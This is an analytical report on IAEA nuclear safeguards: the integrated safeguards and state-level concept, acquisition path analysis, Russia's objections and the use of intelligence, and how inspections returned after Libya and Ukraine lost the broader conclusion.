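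The IAEA maintains that safeguards became more effective overall. In 2014 it reported that random inspections at plants handling loose nuclear material, such as powders and liquids, covered more material and deterred diversion better. It also said that evaluating all its information about a state had exposed undeclared material or activities "in a number of cases". Both claims are plausible, but the agency gave no figures and named no cases. The second claim also concerns the wider search for undeclared activities and does not show that inspectors could safely visit declared sites less often.

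The IAEA may not have kept up the wider search everywhere. Several states with large nuclear industries told Rockwood that requests for access under their protocols had dropped to zero between 2011 and 2015, and one attributed this to a temporary change in IAEA policy. Only one state and Euratom reported any request to visit an undeclared location. Analysts may have kept searching from their desks in those years, but inspectors' rights of access were part of the justification for visiting declared sites less often.

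No state is publicly known to have diverted nuclear material while under integrated safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the IAEA applies integrated safeguards only where it has already found nothing suspicious, and few of those states would be likely to cheat under any system. Any undetected diversion would also be missing from the public record.

By 2022 the IAEA had very roughly 900 state-years of experience with integrated safeguards, assuming the number of states grew steadily between the known counts. If one in a thousand of these states diverted material in a given year (an invented rate) and inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting each diversion, the probability of detecting none over that time would be about 44%. With a 20% chance of detection, it would be about 84%. A clean record is therefore more likely if inspectors are bad at detecting diversion, unless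 better inspection also deters states from trying.

Figures on how often inspectors met their own targets would be more informative. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, looked for such figures in the IAEA's yearly implementation reports. FDD (2017) notes that the guidelines for integrated safeguards still set minimum targets for how much material inspectors must verify and how promptly. But in 2010 the IAEA stopped reporting how well it had verified the material easiest to turn into a bomb, and its report for 2015 gave no results against inspection targets.

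## How the state-level concept sets a country's inspections

The IAEA used to set inspection targets facility by facility. It now increasingly plans inspections for a country as a whole, starting from the ways that country could obtain material for a bomb.

People often confuse three terms used to describe this system. The state-level concept is the general idea of planning safeguards around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, and it covers every state with a safeguards agreement. A state-level approach is the internal IAEA document that applies the concept to one country. Integrated safeguards, which involve fewer routine inspections, are available only to states for which the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion.

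People confuse state-level approaches with integrated safeguards partly because, for over a decade, every country with one also had the other. The IAEA put its first state-level approach into effect in 2001, though it did not use the name "state-level concept" until 2004. By August 2014 it had approaches for 53 states, all of them under integrated safeguards. It has since written approaches for dozens of states without the broader conclusion, and in those states an approach does not by itself bring fewer inspections.

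### Listing the routes to a bomb

The IAEA's state evaluation group for the country writes the approach. The group starts with general objectives that depend only on the type of safeguards agreement. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA tries to detect any diversion of declared material, any undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and any undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the state. The objectives are narrower for the five nuclear-weapon states and for three states with older agreements, because their agreements cover only certain facilities or items.

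The group then carries out an acquisition path analysis, which lists the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain weapon-usable material. Each path is a chain of steps, such as stealing spent fuel, separating the plutonium and turning it into metal. According to Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*, the IAEA treats a path as plausible if the state could use it to obtain a significant quantity within five years. The analysis does not cover designing or assembling the weapon. For each step, the group sets a technical objective, such as detecting the theft of spent fuel from a reactor.

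The IAEA already used path analysis in the 1980s to write the Safeguards Criteria, but it published only the resulting checks, without the objectives behind them. By the IAEA's own account, inspectors then concentrated on completing the list of checks. A state-level approach records the objectives, so the agency can replace one check with another that serves the same purpose at lower cost.

A bigger change is that the IAEA uses path analysis to estimate what each state could do and how long it would take, whereas under the Criteria it assumed that any state might already be able to turn stolen material into bomb parts. A country whose chemists have separated plutonium in a laboratory has a shorter route from spent fuel to a bomb than one that has never tried, so the IAEA has a reason to check the first country's spent fuel more often.

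The analysis does not consider whether a government wants a bomb. Two states with the same reactors, laboratories and trained staff should get the same list of paths, even if one has threatened to leave the NPT. Leaving this out makes sense because analysts can find out whether a country has a shielded laboratory but cannot reliably predict what its leaders will want in five years. It also makes the plan easier to defend as non-discriminatory. A state's conduct can still affect its inspections later, when the IAEA decides how often and how thoroughly to check each step.

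### A conversion plant and a research reactor

In 2014 the IAEA illustrated the method with a state that has declared a research reactor and a uranium conversion plant, which turns purified ore into the chemical forms needed for fuel or enrichment. The state could divert uranium from the plant, secretly shape it into pieces called targets, and place them in the declared reactor, where neutrons would turn some of the uranium into plutonium. It could then separate the plutonium at a secret site.

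The IAEA gives the steps and objectives for this route, but it matches objectives to measures only in a separate example about stolen spent fuel. The last column of the table applies the same matching to the targets.

| Step | Where it happens | What the IAEA tries to detect | Measures that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal uranium | Declared conversion plant | Diversion of declared uranium | Material accounting and inspections |
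| Make targets | Secret workshop | Undeclared target manufacture | Analysis of open sources; visits under an additional protocol |
| Irradiate targets | Declared research reactor | Misuse of the reactor | Checks of the reactor's design; inspections |
| Separate plutonium | Secret reprocessing site | Undeclared reprocessing | Analysis of open sources; visits under an additional protocol |

Because the state has to complete every step and the IAEA needs to notice only one, the agency can put most of its effort where detection is easiest. At the conversion plant, inspectors can rely on their ordinary accounting checks. At the reactor, they can look for unexplained objects near the core and for new positions for irradiating material.

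The two secret steps are harder to detect. From outside, a workshop that shapes uranium metal can look like any other small factory. Reprocessing is more likely to leave traces because it requires heavy shielding and handles intensely radioactive material. If the state has no additional protocol, the IAEA has to rely mainly on desk analysis and, as a last resort, a special inspection.

How often inspectors need to check also depends on how quickly the state could make plutonium. By a common rule of thumb, a reactor makes at most about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. A 10-megawatt research reactor would therefore have to run at full power for at least 800 days to make 8 kg. If the state stole all the uranium at the start, a yearly stocktaking at the conversion plant could expose the loss well before the reactor had made enough plutonium. With a 100-megawatt reactor, the irradiation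 might take less than three months, and a yearly check could come too late.

The same state could also steal the reactor's spent fuel and reprocess it, or enrich the stolen uranium in a secret plant. Secret reprocessing is a step in both plutonium routes, and stealing uranium from the conversion plant is a step in both the target and enrichment routes. The IAEA gives an objective more weight if it covers several paths, so detecting either of those steps would, other things being equal, rank above detecting the secret workshop. A state with its own uranium deposits might also mine ore in secret, and even perfect inspections at the conversion plant would not detect that.

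### From priorities to a yearly plan

In setting priorities, the IAEA also considers how capable the state is of completing the path, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, and whether the agency has an effective way to detect the step. Ranking hard-to-detect steps low avoids wasted effort, but it could leave a whole path poorly covered if every step on it is hard to detect.

The team lists more than one measure for each objective where possible and compares their costs. At the research reactor, it might choose between frequent inspections and a camera that sends images to headquarters, with a few unannounced visits to check the camera for tampering. The team then writes an annual implementation plan, which schedules work in the field and at headquarters. It can change the plan during the year if something unexpected turns up.

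Afterwards the IAEA reviews whether the planned work was enough to meet the objectives, whether staff completed it, and whether they did it well enough. If the work fell short, the team may schedule more. The team can use detection probabilities as targets only at declared sites. For undeclared activities, the approach describes the effort needed only in general terms, and the team fills in the details each year. The review can therefore be much stricter about the conversion plant than about the search for a secret reprocessing site.

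### Six facts about a state, and how factual they are

The IAEA uses six "state-specific factors" to adapt this procedure to a country. It calls the list exhaustive and says all six are objective and exclude political considerations. The last column of the table gives a more cautious reading.

| Factor | What it may change | Fact or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement and latest safeguards conclusion | Objectives, available measures and inspection plans | Both are on record, but the conclusion itself involves judgement |
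| Nuclear industry and related technical capabilities | Paths, technical objectives and their priorities | Facts about existing plants; judgement about how fast the state could build missing ones |
| Technical capabilities of the national or regional accounting system | Scope for joint inspections and for using national inspection data | Mostly fact |
| Whether the IAEA can use certain measures in the state | Choice, frequency and intensity of measures | Mostly fact |
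| Cooperation between the state and the IAEA | Focus, frequency and intensity of work | Facts that need a good deal of judgement to interpret |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Choice, frequency and intensity of measures, and how staff evaluate the results | Facts that need a good deal of judgement to interpret |

A country's accounting system is among the easier factors to assess. The IAEA can find out whether national inspectors visit the plants and have their own measuring equipment, and whether their accounts meet international standards of accuracy. If so, IAEA and national inspectors can share equipment and visits, although the IAEA keeps the right to take its own measurements. Whether a measure is possible is also mostly a practical matter. If a country cannot arrange for a camera to send data abroad, for example, the team has to choose another measure.

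Cooperation is much harder to judge. The IAEA considers whether the state submits complete reports on time, whether it grants inspectors visas and access, and how it responds to questions. Staff can count late reports, but they must still judge how many justify an extra inspection. They also can't always distinguish obstruction from a shortage of staff. A government that takes six months to explain a discrepancy may be hiding something, or it may have only two people in its safeguards office.

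Prompt reports make inspections easier to plan, which is a good practical reason to reward them with less inspection work. They are weaker evidence of honesty than access to a place the state did not expect inspectors to choose. A state with a secret enrichment plant can file its declared accounts on time with little extra effort, but unexpected access is harder to fake.

The IAEA's experience in a country is a factor that includes some practical problems unrelated to trust. Inspectors may need different equipment because a spent fuel pond is hard to see into or power cuts interrupt the cameras. The factor also includes the number and type of unresolved anomalies. Staff can count the anomalies, but they have to judge whether five small accounting errors matter more or less than one unexplained uranium particle.

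These two factors take a state's behaviour into account, although the path analysis leaves out its intentions. The IAEA can truthfully say that it does not try to guess what a government wants, but refusing access or leaving questions unanswered can still lead to more inspections. That seems sensible, and IAEA reports to its members had mentioned such factors, under various names, since 1978. Considering behaviour also explains why some governments question whether cooperation can be an objective factor.

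### How much freedom the IAEA has

The IAEA has much less freedom at declared sites in a state without the broader conclusion. It may write an approach for such a state, but checks based on the Safeguards Criteria remain the "primary basis" for meeting the objectives there. If the state with the conversion plant had not received the conclusion, inspectors would still broadly follow the standard timetable, though the team could vary some details. For instance, the operator might file time-stamped electronic declarations that it cannot later withdraw, and inspectors could compare a random selection with what they find at the plant.

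Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion, it can depart further from the timetable. It was cautious at first, reducing some inspections but still starting from the Criteria. Bytchkov and Cooley describe this first version of integrated safeguards as the old facility inspections with the protocol's measures added. In 2014 the IAEA began rewriting the 53 existing approaches around prioritised objectives, and it finished in 2016.

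The agency cannot add a measure that the safeguards agreement or protocol does not allow, however worrying an acquisition path looks, and it must consult the state before changing how inspectors work in the field. The agreement's ceilings on inspection effort still apply, but the IAEA says that for some types of facility they are much higher than the effort it needs. It can therefore often increase inspections, as well as reduce them, without new legal powers.

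The IAEA discusses relevant parts of the state-level approach with the country's government, especially those that affect inspections, but keeps the full document internal. Bytchkov and Cooley point out that no one has independently assessed how well these approaches work. Other governments cannot tell whether two similar countries receive similar treatment.

### What the IAEA changed after using it

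By the end of 2019 the IAEA had written approaches for 132 of the 183 states where it was applying safeguards agreements. Bytchkov and Cooley break the total down as follows:

| Group | States | States with an approach |
|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusion | 69 | 67 |
| Protocol in force, no broader conclusion | 62 | 37 |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement only | 44 | 27 |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | 1 |
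| Older agreements covering specific items | 3 | 0 |

Excluding the one nuclear-weapon state, the other 131 states with an approach held 97% of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements, according to the IAEA (2020). All 27 states with an approach in the third row had little or no nuclear material. The IAEA had not finished an approach for any of the ten states in that row with larger holdings or nuclear facilities. A careful analysis of possible routes would be especially useful for these states, because the IAEA lacks the protocol's wider access there.

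In July 2018, the Director General reported to the Board on lessons from states under integrated safeguards, at the request of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of IAEA members. The agency's next steps suggest that differences between its own teams were a central problem. Aparo and Renis (2019), in *Implementation of Safeguards at the State level*, explained that the agency was still expanding its internal guidance to keep approaches consistent. According to Bytchkov and Cooley, the two officials also acknowledged concerns about how the state evaluation groups worked and how thorough their reviews were. A new template for State Evaluation Reports now requires each group to check that its path analysis is still valid.

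Two competent teams could reach different conclusions about equally capable countries. Suppose each studies a country that has never separated plutonium. One team thinks such a country could build a plant and produce 8 kg in four years, while the other thinks it would take six. Under the five-year limit, only the first team has a path to cover.

In 2019 the IAEA began a project to reduce such differences, initially for states with the broader conclusion. It completed the project in 2023 and adopted a new internal procedure in 2024. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the main changes. Specialists from 13 countries, including the United States and Russia, and from the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing a significant quantity. They also specified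 the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a facility. All teams now start from the same assumptions and use the same software.

The new procedure divides paths into near-term (two years or less), medium-term (two to five years) and long-term (five years or more). Each path gets a coverage goal, which is higher if the path is short or involves sensitive material or processes, such as separated plutonium or enrichment. The team then sets a performance target for each step so that the steps together meet the path's goal. This also reduces the risk of giving every difficult step a low priority.

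The IAEA's report gives no formula for combining the steps, but a simple model shows why the targets matter. If each step on the conversion-plant route has an independent chance *p* of detection, the chance of detecting the route is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)

Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting each of two steps at declared sites and a 10% chance of detecting each of two secret steps. Their chance of detecting at least one step is then about 80%. If analysts instead believed the chance for each secret step was 40%, the chance at each declared site could fall to 25% and the overall chance would still be about 80%. A team could therefore justify far fewer inspections by being optimistic about detecting the secret steps, which is the part of its work that is hardest to test.

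To detect secret steps, the IAEA combines visits under the additional protocol with analysis at headquarters. It also reassesses at set intervals how close the state is to being able to build enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants, which gives it some chance of noticing when the state has moved closer than an old estimate indicated.

By the end of June 2025, the IAEA had used the new method to write or update approaches for 45 of the 75 states that had received the broader conclusion in the findings for 2024. Almost all of the 45 could expect the same number of field visits as before or fewer, and a few slightly more. The IAEA notes that this result suited its need to stay within existing resources. Without seeing the coverage goals, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency based them on risk or on what it could afford.

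The agency also calls the results consistent and reproducible. Consistency addresses the complaint that similar states might receive different treatment, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. If the standard time assumed for a secret reprocessing plant is too long, every team will underestimate the danger in the same way, whereas before some might have been more cautious. The IAEA is now adapting the method to states without the broader conclusion.

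## The dispute over the state-level concept

The IAEA has written state-level approaches for most of the countries it inspects, but Russia maintains that the Board never authorised it to plan inspections this way. Other governments have asked whether it is fair to tailor inspections to each country, and whether foreign intelligence services can influence those inspections. After more than a decade of argument, some of these questions have good answers, but governments still have to trust the agency's assurances on others.

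### From the first questions to an "experiment"

For years hardly anyone objected. In 2002 the Board took note of the framework for integrated safeguards and asked the Director General to proceed with it, and the General Conference repeatedly encouraged the work. But in June 2012 several governments complained in the Board that they could not distinguish the state-level concept from integrated safeguards or tell which states the IAEA was already applying the concept to.

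Mayhew, in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2020), interviewed former officials and diplomats to find out what had changed. In 2010 Herman Nackaerts, then head of safeguards, had told a symposium that the agency's methods were about twenty years old and relied too much on fixed criteria. He probably meant to describe a gradual development, but many diplomats thought he was announcing a new policy. The annual report the Board discussed in June 2012 was then specific about matters the agency had previously left vague, such as its use of state-specific factors. A year earlier the Board had also found Syria in non-compliance, a decision that, according to Mayhew, relied heavily on American intelligence.

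The IAEA added to the suspicion by calling its method "information-driven safeguards". It used the phrase partly because its advisers feared that the alternative, "risk-informed", would sound subjective. Some governments took the phrase to mean that intelligence reports would determine where inspectors went, and the agency stopped using it after 2011.

In 2012 the Russian delegation accused the Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, of making decisions "behind closed doors". The General Conference asked for a report, which the Director General, Yukiya Amano, delivered in August 2013. The report was poorly received. People who attended the Board meeting told Mayhew that one senior official distinguished the state-level concept from integrated safeguards while another said they were the same. The Board took note of the report, Amano promised a fuller one, and the General Conference specified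 that it should go to the Board "for consideration and action".

The IAEA then consulted its members, which it could have done earlier. In November 2013 it invited written comments from all of them, and between January and July 2014 it ran six technical meetings, including one on the state-specific factors and another on the use of information. Former IAEA officials and diplomats told Mayhew that both sides had benefited. The supplementary document of August 2014 pleased even some of the vocal critics.

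Amano asked the Board only to take note of that document, which it did in September. The General Conference then adopted a resolution stating that the state-level concept "does not, and will not" introduce additional rights or obligations. In 2015 members added that the IAEA must keep strictly to existing agreements and consult each state about its approach, according to NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), a report from a joint Russian and American expert project.

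Russia was not satisfied. In 2025 a Russian delegate, Mikhail Kondratenkov, told a meeting of NPT members that his government was still waiting for a comprehensive report, which the Board should consider and approve (*Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). He was sharper at the treaty's review conference in May 2026, saying that until the Board has such a report to decide on, state-level approaches remain "merely an experiment conducted by the Secretariat and interested States" (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

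The word "experiment" makes more sense as a legal claim than as a description of a method already used in well over a hundred states. In the same speech, Kondratenkov said the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban treaty was operating in "test mode" until the treaty enters into force. In both cases, Russia accepts that the system is running but considers its status provisional. The phrase "interested States" also implies that a government may decline to take part, but the IAEA promises to consult governments without asking their permission.

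### Whether the Board had to approve the change

Russia can reasonably argue that the state-level concept is a large enough change to be a matter of policy, which governments should decide. The Board approved the model safeguards agreement and the model additional protocol, and the framework it endorsed in 2002 covered only states with the broader conclusion. The state-level concept applies to every state under safeguards and changes how the agency decides where to concentrate its inspections.

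The Secretariat says it has gained no new powers, because it adjusts inspections only within existing agreements. Some governments suspected that the concept was a way to obtain the information and access provided by an additional protocol from states that had not accepted one, which the IAEA denied in 2014. Mayhew argues that a technical change in how the agency uses its existing powers does not need the Board's approval. The Safeguards Criteria are a good precedent. The Secretariat drew them up in informal consultation with members, and it is hard to see why state-level approaches would need a formal decision when the Criteria did not.

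Specialists disagree about how clearly the law supports state-level verification. The common view is that the old focus on declared sites was only a habit. Valery Bytchkov, one of the Russian participants in the expert project, told Mayhew that the first part of the agreement contains principles that support state-level verification, but the second part contains procedures that assume inspection facility by facility. In his view, that is why the IAEA needed the protocol. If he is right, Russia's objection is strongest for states without a protocol, where less has changed because inspectors still largely follow the Criteria.

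The reply that the concept creates no new rights or duties settles the narrower legal question reasonably well, especially since the General Conference adopted it in a resolution. But the reply leaves open who should decide how the agency uses its existing rights. A tax office that stops auditing firms in rotation and starts choosing them by risk may need no new powers, but legislators could still want a say in the change. Amano said that the Secretariat does the technical work and members make policy. Russia and the Secretariat could both accept this and still disagree about whether inspection planning is technical work or policy.

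They also interpret the Board's actions differently. Mayhew explains that Board members usually treat "taking note" of a document as approving it. By that custom, the Board approved descriptions of the state-level concept in 2013 and 2014, but Russia wants an explicit decision. A vote could end this part of the argument, but the Secretariat has reason to be wary of one because the Board's 35 governments might bargain over the method, and a rejection would cast doubt on every existing approach.

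### Whether different treatment is unfair

Some governments objected that two countries with identical reactors could now receive different inspection schedules, partly because IAEA staff judge their cooperation differently. Some also argued that considering the technical capability of a country's national accounting system puts developing countries at a disadvantage, because they are the least likely to have an advanced one. According to Mayhew, one state that was about to come under integrated safeguards feared that it would lose even its broader conclusion because of a weak accounting system.

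Defenders of the concept reply that the uniform timetable was also unfair, because it treated different states the same way. A yearly visit would give ample warning in a country that needs three years to turn stolen spent fuel into weapon material, but would probably come too late in one that needs four months. This argument is enough to show that different schedules are not discriminatory in themselves.

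It is harder to establish that the IAEA treats similar states alike. The IAEA promises to use the same general objectives and procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and it has committed itself to an exhaustive list of six factors. Staff therefore cannot add a seventh, but a broad heading such as "the Agency's experience" still leaves them considerable discretion. The IAEA also said that it did not aim to "shift verification effort from one group of States to another". Governments could check this if the IAEA published inspection days for each group of states over time.

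On accounting systems, Mayhew points out that none of the six factors is a minimum requirement for the broader conclusion. The agency also offers advice and training to countries with weak accounting systems. He concedes that a weak system creates more work for inspectors, and that if the IAEA could not afford that work in a particular year, the state might in theory miss the conclusion. He thinks a lasting disadvantage is unlikely because the agency has its own reasons to fix the problem, but a poor country could still miss the conclusion for a year.

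Several governments also objected that cooperation is too vague to measure. Mayhew replies that time stamps can record much of what the IAEA looks at, such as late reports and delayed visas. The agency's list of indicators also covers its own conduct, such as whether it sends inspection results on time. This is sensible because either side may be at fault for a slow exchange.

Jill Cooley, a former IAEA official, has pointed out that poor cooperation does not change the routes by which a state could obtain weapon material, so it does not change the objectives of inspection or their order of priority. It can only change how much checking the agency does to meet them. This limits subjective judgement but does not eliminate it.

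### Intelligence from other states

At an IAEA symposium in October 2014, Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative on the Board, complained that members had to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He warned that the agency could become a supranational body for collecting and analysing intelligence. His fear had some basis, because the United States had used false information to justify invading Iraq in 2003.

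The Secretariat answers that foreign intelligence is a very small part of the information it uses. In 2014 the IAEA reported that it received about 700,000 accounting entries and 2,100 protocol declarations a year. Other governments sent it about 150 reports of nuclear-related orders that suppliers had refused. Much of the remaining outside information is mundane. For example, staff compare a state's declared stocks of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some medical machines use the metal as shielding.

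Those numbers are a poor measure of influence. Inspectors rarely go anywhere new because of an accounting entry, but one tip about a secret building can redirect months of their work. Outside information also matters more in a country with few declared activities and no protocol, because its government and routine inspections supply little information.

The agency's stronger reply is that it tests the information it receives. Staff check a tip against other information and take any remaining questions to the state before going further. The IAEA says it has found some tips accurate and others not credible, and that it resolves most of the concerns they raise. In its best-known test, before the Iraq war, the agency quickly concluded that some of the material behind the American case was not authentic. As Mayhew argues, this is good evidence that a powerful member cannot simply dictate a finding.

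Even careful checking of tips cannot correct the bias that arises when states withhold some of them. Suppose that ten states each have a hidden laboratory, and that a foreign intelligence service knows about all ten but reports only the five in rival countries. If inspectors find 80% of the laboratories they hear about and 10% of the others (invented figures), they will find an average of four in the rival countries and 0.5 in the friendly ones. Every accusation would be true, but the selective reporting would still favour the service's friends.

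The usual remedy for biased information is to have more suppliers, and Russia has been one of them. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, recalls that Russia disclosed information about South Africa's weapons work in the early 1990s. In 2002 it gave the IAEA material that supported the agency's doubts about American claims on Iraq. Smaller countries without spy satellites have less to contribute and have to hope that the large powers' biases roughly cancel out.

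In 2026 Kondratenkov proposed that the IAEA draw conclusions only from information whose credibility it is ready to defend in open debate. This rule is reasonable when the agency accuses a state of a violation. If it also applied to the choice of where to look, inspectors would have to ignore any lead whose supplier insisted on secrecy. The agency can avoid most of this conflict by treating a tip as a reason to look and basing its conclusions on what its own inspectors find, which it says it does. This approach fails when a government refuses access, because inspectors then cannot confirm or dismiss the tip.

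### Equal treatment that outsiders cannot check

The IAEA does not show the full state-level approach even to the state concerned, so no government can compare its own approach with another state's. In NTI's report, Berdennikov and three other specialists list legality, effectiveness, efficiency and non-discrimination among the principles that safeguards should follow. They also include transparency, because without it states cannot judge whether the Secretariat is following the other principles.

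The IAEA Secretariat answered this objection by promising to consult each government about any factors that might affect inspections in the field, both while writing the approach and when applying it. A departmental committee also reviews every new approach. Consultation lets a government correct mistakes, for instance by pointing out that a plant has closed, and learn what inspectors plan to do. But the government does not learn through consultation whether another country with the same plants and the same record received fewer visits, so it has no way to test the agency's assurance.

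Publishing every state-level approach would help a cheating state, so the specialists suggested several less risky steps. The IAEA could report, country by country, on its own performance and the state's. It could also revive the classified technical report it used to send to members, or appoint a "safeguards auditor". An auditor looks the most promising, since one person or panel with full access could compare similar states and tell the Board whether the IAEA treated them alike, without revealing the approaches. This would work only if both Russia and the United States trusted the auditor.

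### What Russian and American specialists agreed on

The expert project began in early 2019, when NTI and the Center for Energy and Security Studies, a think tank in Moscow, brought together former diplomats, former IAEA officials and academics. They met in Russia and Austria that year and online in 2020, and took part in a personal capacity. Officials from both governments attended some meetings as observers.

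The organisers expected the participants to divide by nationality, but according to NTI they often did not. Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA tended to agree with each other, sometimes against former officials of national governments. This suggests that part of the dispute comes from the different positions of inspectors and diplomats. People who have planned inspections know how much judgement the old rules also required, while diplomats have to defend the results to governments that have not seen the reasoning.

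Berdennikov wrote the project's set of principles with Anton Khlopkov, who headed the Moscow think tank; Thomas Countryman, a former American diplomat; and John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office. They accepted that the measures and their intensity would differ between states according to objective factors. They also wanted the IAEA to apply common objectives to states with similar agreements and to exclude political considerations. In their view, it should not use the concept to replace a missing protocol, or cut costs at the expense of detection. On intelligence, they agreed that the Secretariat should analyse any relevant information, base its conclusions on its own safeguards work and be prepared to defend them before the Board.

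This is substantial common ground, given that Berdennikov had been one of the concept's most prominent critics. It leaves a fairly small gap between the specialists and the Russian government. The four specialists wanted the Secretariat to report to the Board on why it had changed its methods and to list all the factors it uses. Unlike Russia's official statements, they did not make the use of state-level approaches conditional on the Board's approval.

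The specialists from both countries also shared some of the critics' doubts. Bytchkov and Cooley, for example, asked for standard methods and measurable targets, which the IAEA introduced in its 2024 procedure. The critics were right on these points, and the changes improved the agency's method.

### Where governments stand

Hibbs observed in 2014 that the United States and other Western states publicly backed the IAEA's work without reservation. They had good reasons to, since the concept makes it easier to concentrate on hidden programmes, which they worry about most, and many of them have large nuclear industries that benefited from fewer routine inspections. But their unreserved public support also made reasonable questions about consistency look like an attack on the agency.

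Mayhew names only Russia among the critics, but some other countries also had a clear interest in the dispute. Iran has long rejected foreign intelligence about its past nuclear work as fabricated, so it has a stake in how the IAEA treats such material. Hibbs reports that governments also asked whether the agency's deep investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use routinely elsewhere. Much of that investigation went beyond ordinary safeguards, so even countries with no sympathy for Iran had reason to want a clear answer.

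Argentina and Brazil have their own interests in the dispute, which do not depend on siding with Russia against the United States. Both have nuclear industries but no additional protocol, so they would lose most if the IAEA used the state-level concept to apply the protocol's measures to states that had not accepted it. They also run a joint inspectorate that works alongside the IAEA's, and they would want the IAEA to give it proper weight when assessing their accounting.

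### Telling the method from the politics

The wider conflict between Moscow and Washington has affected the debate. Hibbs points to a July 2012 speech in which President Vladimir Putin told Russia's ambassadors to defend national interests more vigorously, citing Libya, Syria and Iran. Russian diplomats also knew that many of the senior staff who had shaped the new methods came from American government laboratories and agencies. In 2026 Kondratenkov criticised the state-level concept in a speech that also condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran.

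The timing does not prove that politics started the dispute. Governments raised their questions in the Board in June 2012, a month before Putin's speech, and Russia was not the only one asking. Hibbs considered the questions good ones. Participants told him that Russia's contributions to technical meetings had been constructive, although Western observers found its behaviour at the 2014 symposium too political. Russia has also continued to help improve safeguards. Kondratenkov said in 2025 that it had contributed money and expertise, though he also complained about the reform in the same speech.

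One way to test whether Russia's objection is about method or politics is to see whether its position changes when the IAEA fixes a specific fault. Kondratenkov did not mention the 2024 procedure in either of his speeches, although it addresses some of the complaints about consistency. This is only weak evidence of a political motive, because a government sincerely concerned about the Board's authority would also keep asking for a decision until it got one. The IAEA could learn more by asking Russia exactly what the 2013 and 2014 reports left out. The dispute would look like one about method if Russia named the missing items and dropped its objection once the Board had approved them, but politics would be the better explanation if Russia kept finding new gaps.

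Governments could also watch whether Russia applies its own standards consistently. If its objections were principled, Russia would demand the same proof for intelligence it supplies as for intelligence from other countries, and would object to an unexplained reduction in inspections in a friendly country as readily as to an unexplained increase. If countries with no stake in the conflict came to accept the concept after seeing the details but Russia did not, that would suggest that Russia's remaining objections had little to do with the method.

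None of these tests would show whether the IAEA is biased, since a government with political motives can still be right. Testing for bias would require comparing pairs of states with similar nuclear industries, agreements and reporting records, where one is an American ally and the other is not. If the allies consistently received lighter inspections, the critics would have a strong case whatever Russia's motives. If the differences disappeared once the comparison allowed for technical capability, the Secretariat would have the evidence it now lacks to support its assurances.

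## Restoring inspections when confidence falls

The IAEA has to draw the broader conclusion again every year, so a state can lose it. The agency then has to decide which of the old inspections to bring back, something it has little practice at. Its yearly lists suggest that only two states have lost the conclusion, Libya and Ukraine. In both cases inspectors had lost access to nuclear material but had not found signs of a weapons programme.

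### Which inspections return, and who decides

Hibbs and colleagues explain that integrated safeguards depend on confidence that a state has no hidden plants for turning civil material into weapon material. If that confidence falls, the agency should in principle return to the standard timetable and check spent fuel every three months instead of once a year. The additional protocol stays in force, so inspectors keep their wider access while they make the extra visits.

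In a country with 20 power reactors, inspecting each reactor quarterly instead of yearly would add 60 inspections a year. Inspections in 2015 averaged about six days in the field, so the increase would take about 360 days, or about 2.5% of the days IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2021. The agency could probably manage this for one country, but not easily for several large ones at once.

Restoring every inspection would often be wasteful. If analysts suspect a secret reprocessing plant, inspectors should check spent fuel more often. If uranium ore has gone missing, extra visits to reactors would help much less than a search for secret conversion or enrichment. The IAEA can use acquisition path analysis to work out which routes to a bomb the new doubt affects and choose inspections accordingly.

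IAEA staff withdraw the conclusion the same way they grant it, through the yearly report to the Board. The Board takes note of that report without voting on each country. It votes when it has to decide whether a state has broken its agreement, so a state can lose the conclusion without anyone formally accusing it of a violation.

This procedure is slow. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) is dated 29 April 2020, so members could have waited almost 16 months to learn of a problem that arose in January 2019. The team for a country can change that country's inspection plan sooner, but the IAEA's explanation of when integrated safeguards begin includes no deadline for restoring the older schedule when they end.

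### Libya and Ukraine

Of the 69 states that had the broader conclusion for 2019, all but Ukraine also had it for 2023, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). Libya had already lost the conclusion in the 2019 report and still lacked it four years later. This comparison would miss any state that lost the conclusion after 2019 and regained it by 2023.

Libya lost the broader conclusion because the IAEA could not verify the government's statements about nuclear material at one location. The IAEA wrote that this continuing problem had "eroded" its ability to apply safeguards to that material. It still concluded that Libya's declared material had remained in peaceful activities, and it kept integrated safeguards partly in place that year.

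A later incident in Libya, possibly at a different site, shows what can go wrong when inspectors cannot visit. In March 2023, inspectors found that ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate were missing from a site outside the government's control. They had planned the visit for 2022 but postponed it for security reasons, according to TRT World's *IAEA says tonnes of uranium missing from Libya site beyond govt control* (2023). Nine days after reporting the loss, the IAEA told its members that most of the material had been found at the site, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for* (2023). The missing amount was a quarter of a significant quantity, and for months the agency could not have known whether it was still there.

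Ukraine's difficulty began when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The Crimean city of Sevastopol has a small research reactor, and in 2015 Russia refused to approve the IAEA's annual report because the agency had listed the reactor as Ukrainian (The Moscow Times' *Russia Refuses to Sign IAEA Report Over Ukraine Reactor*). In 2019 inspectors missed one planned visit there. The IAEA reviewed all its other information about Ukraine, found no cause for concern, and still drew the broader conclusion.

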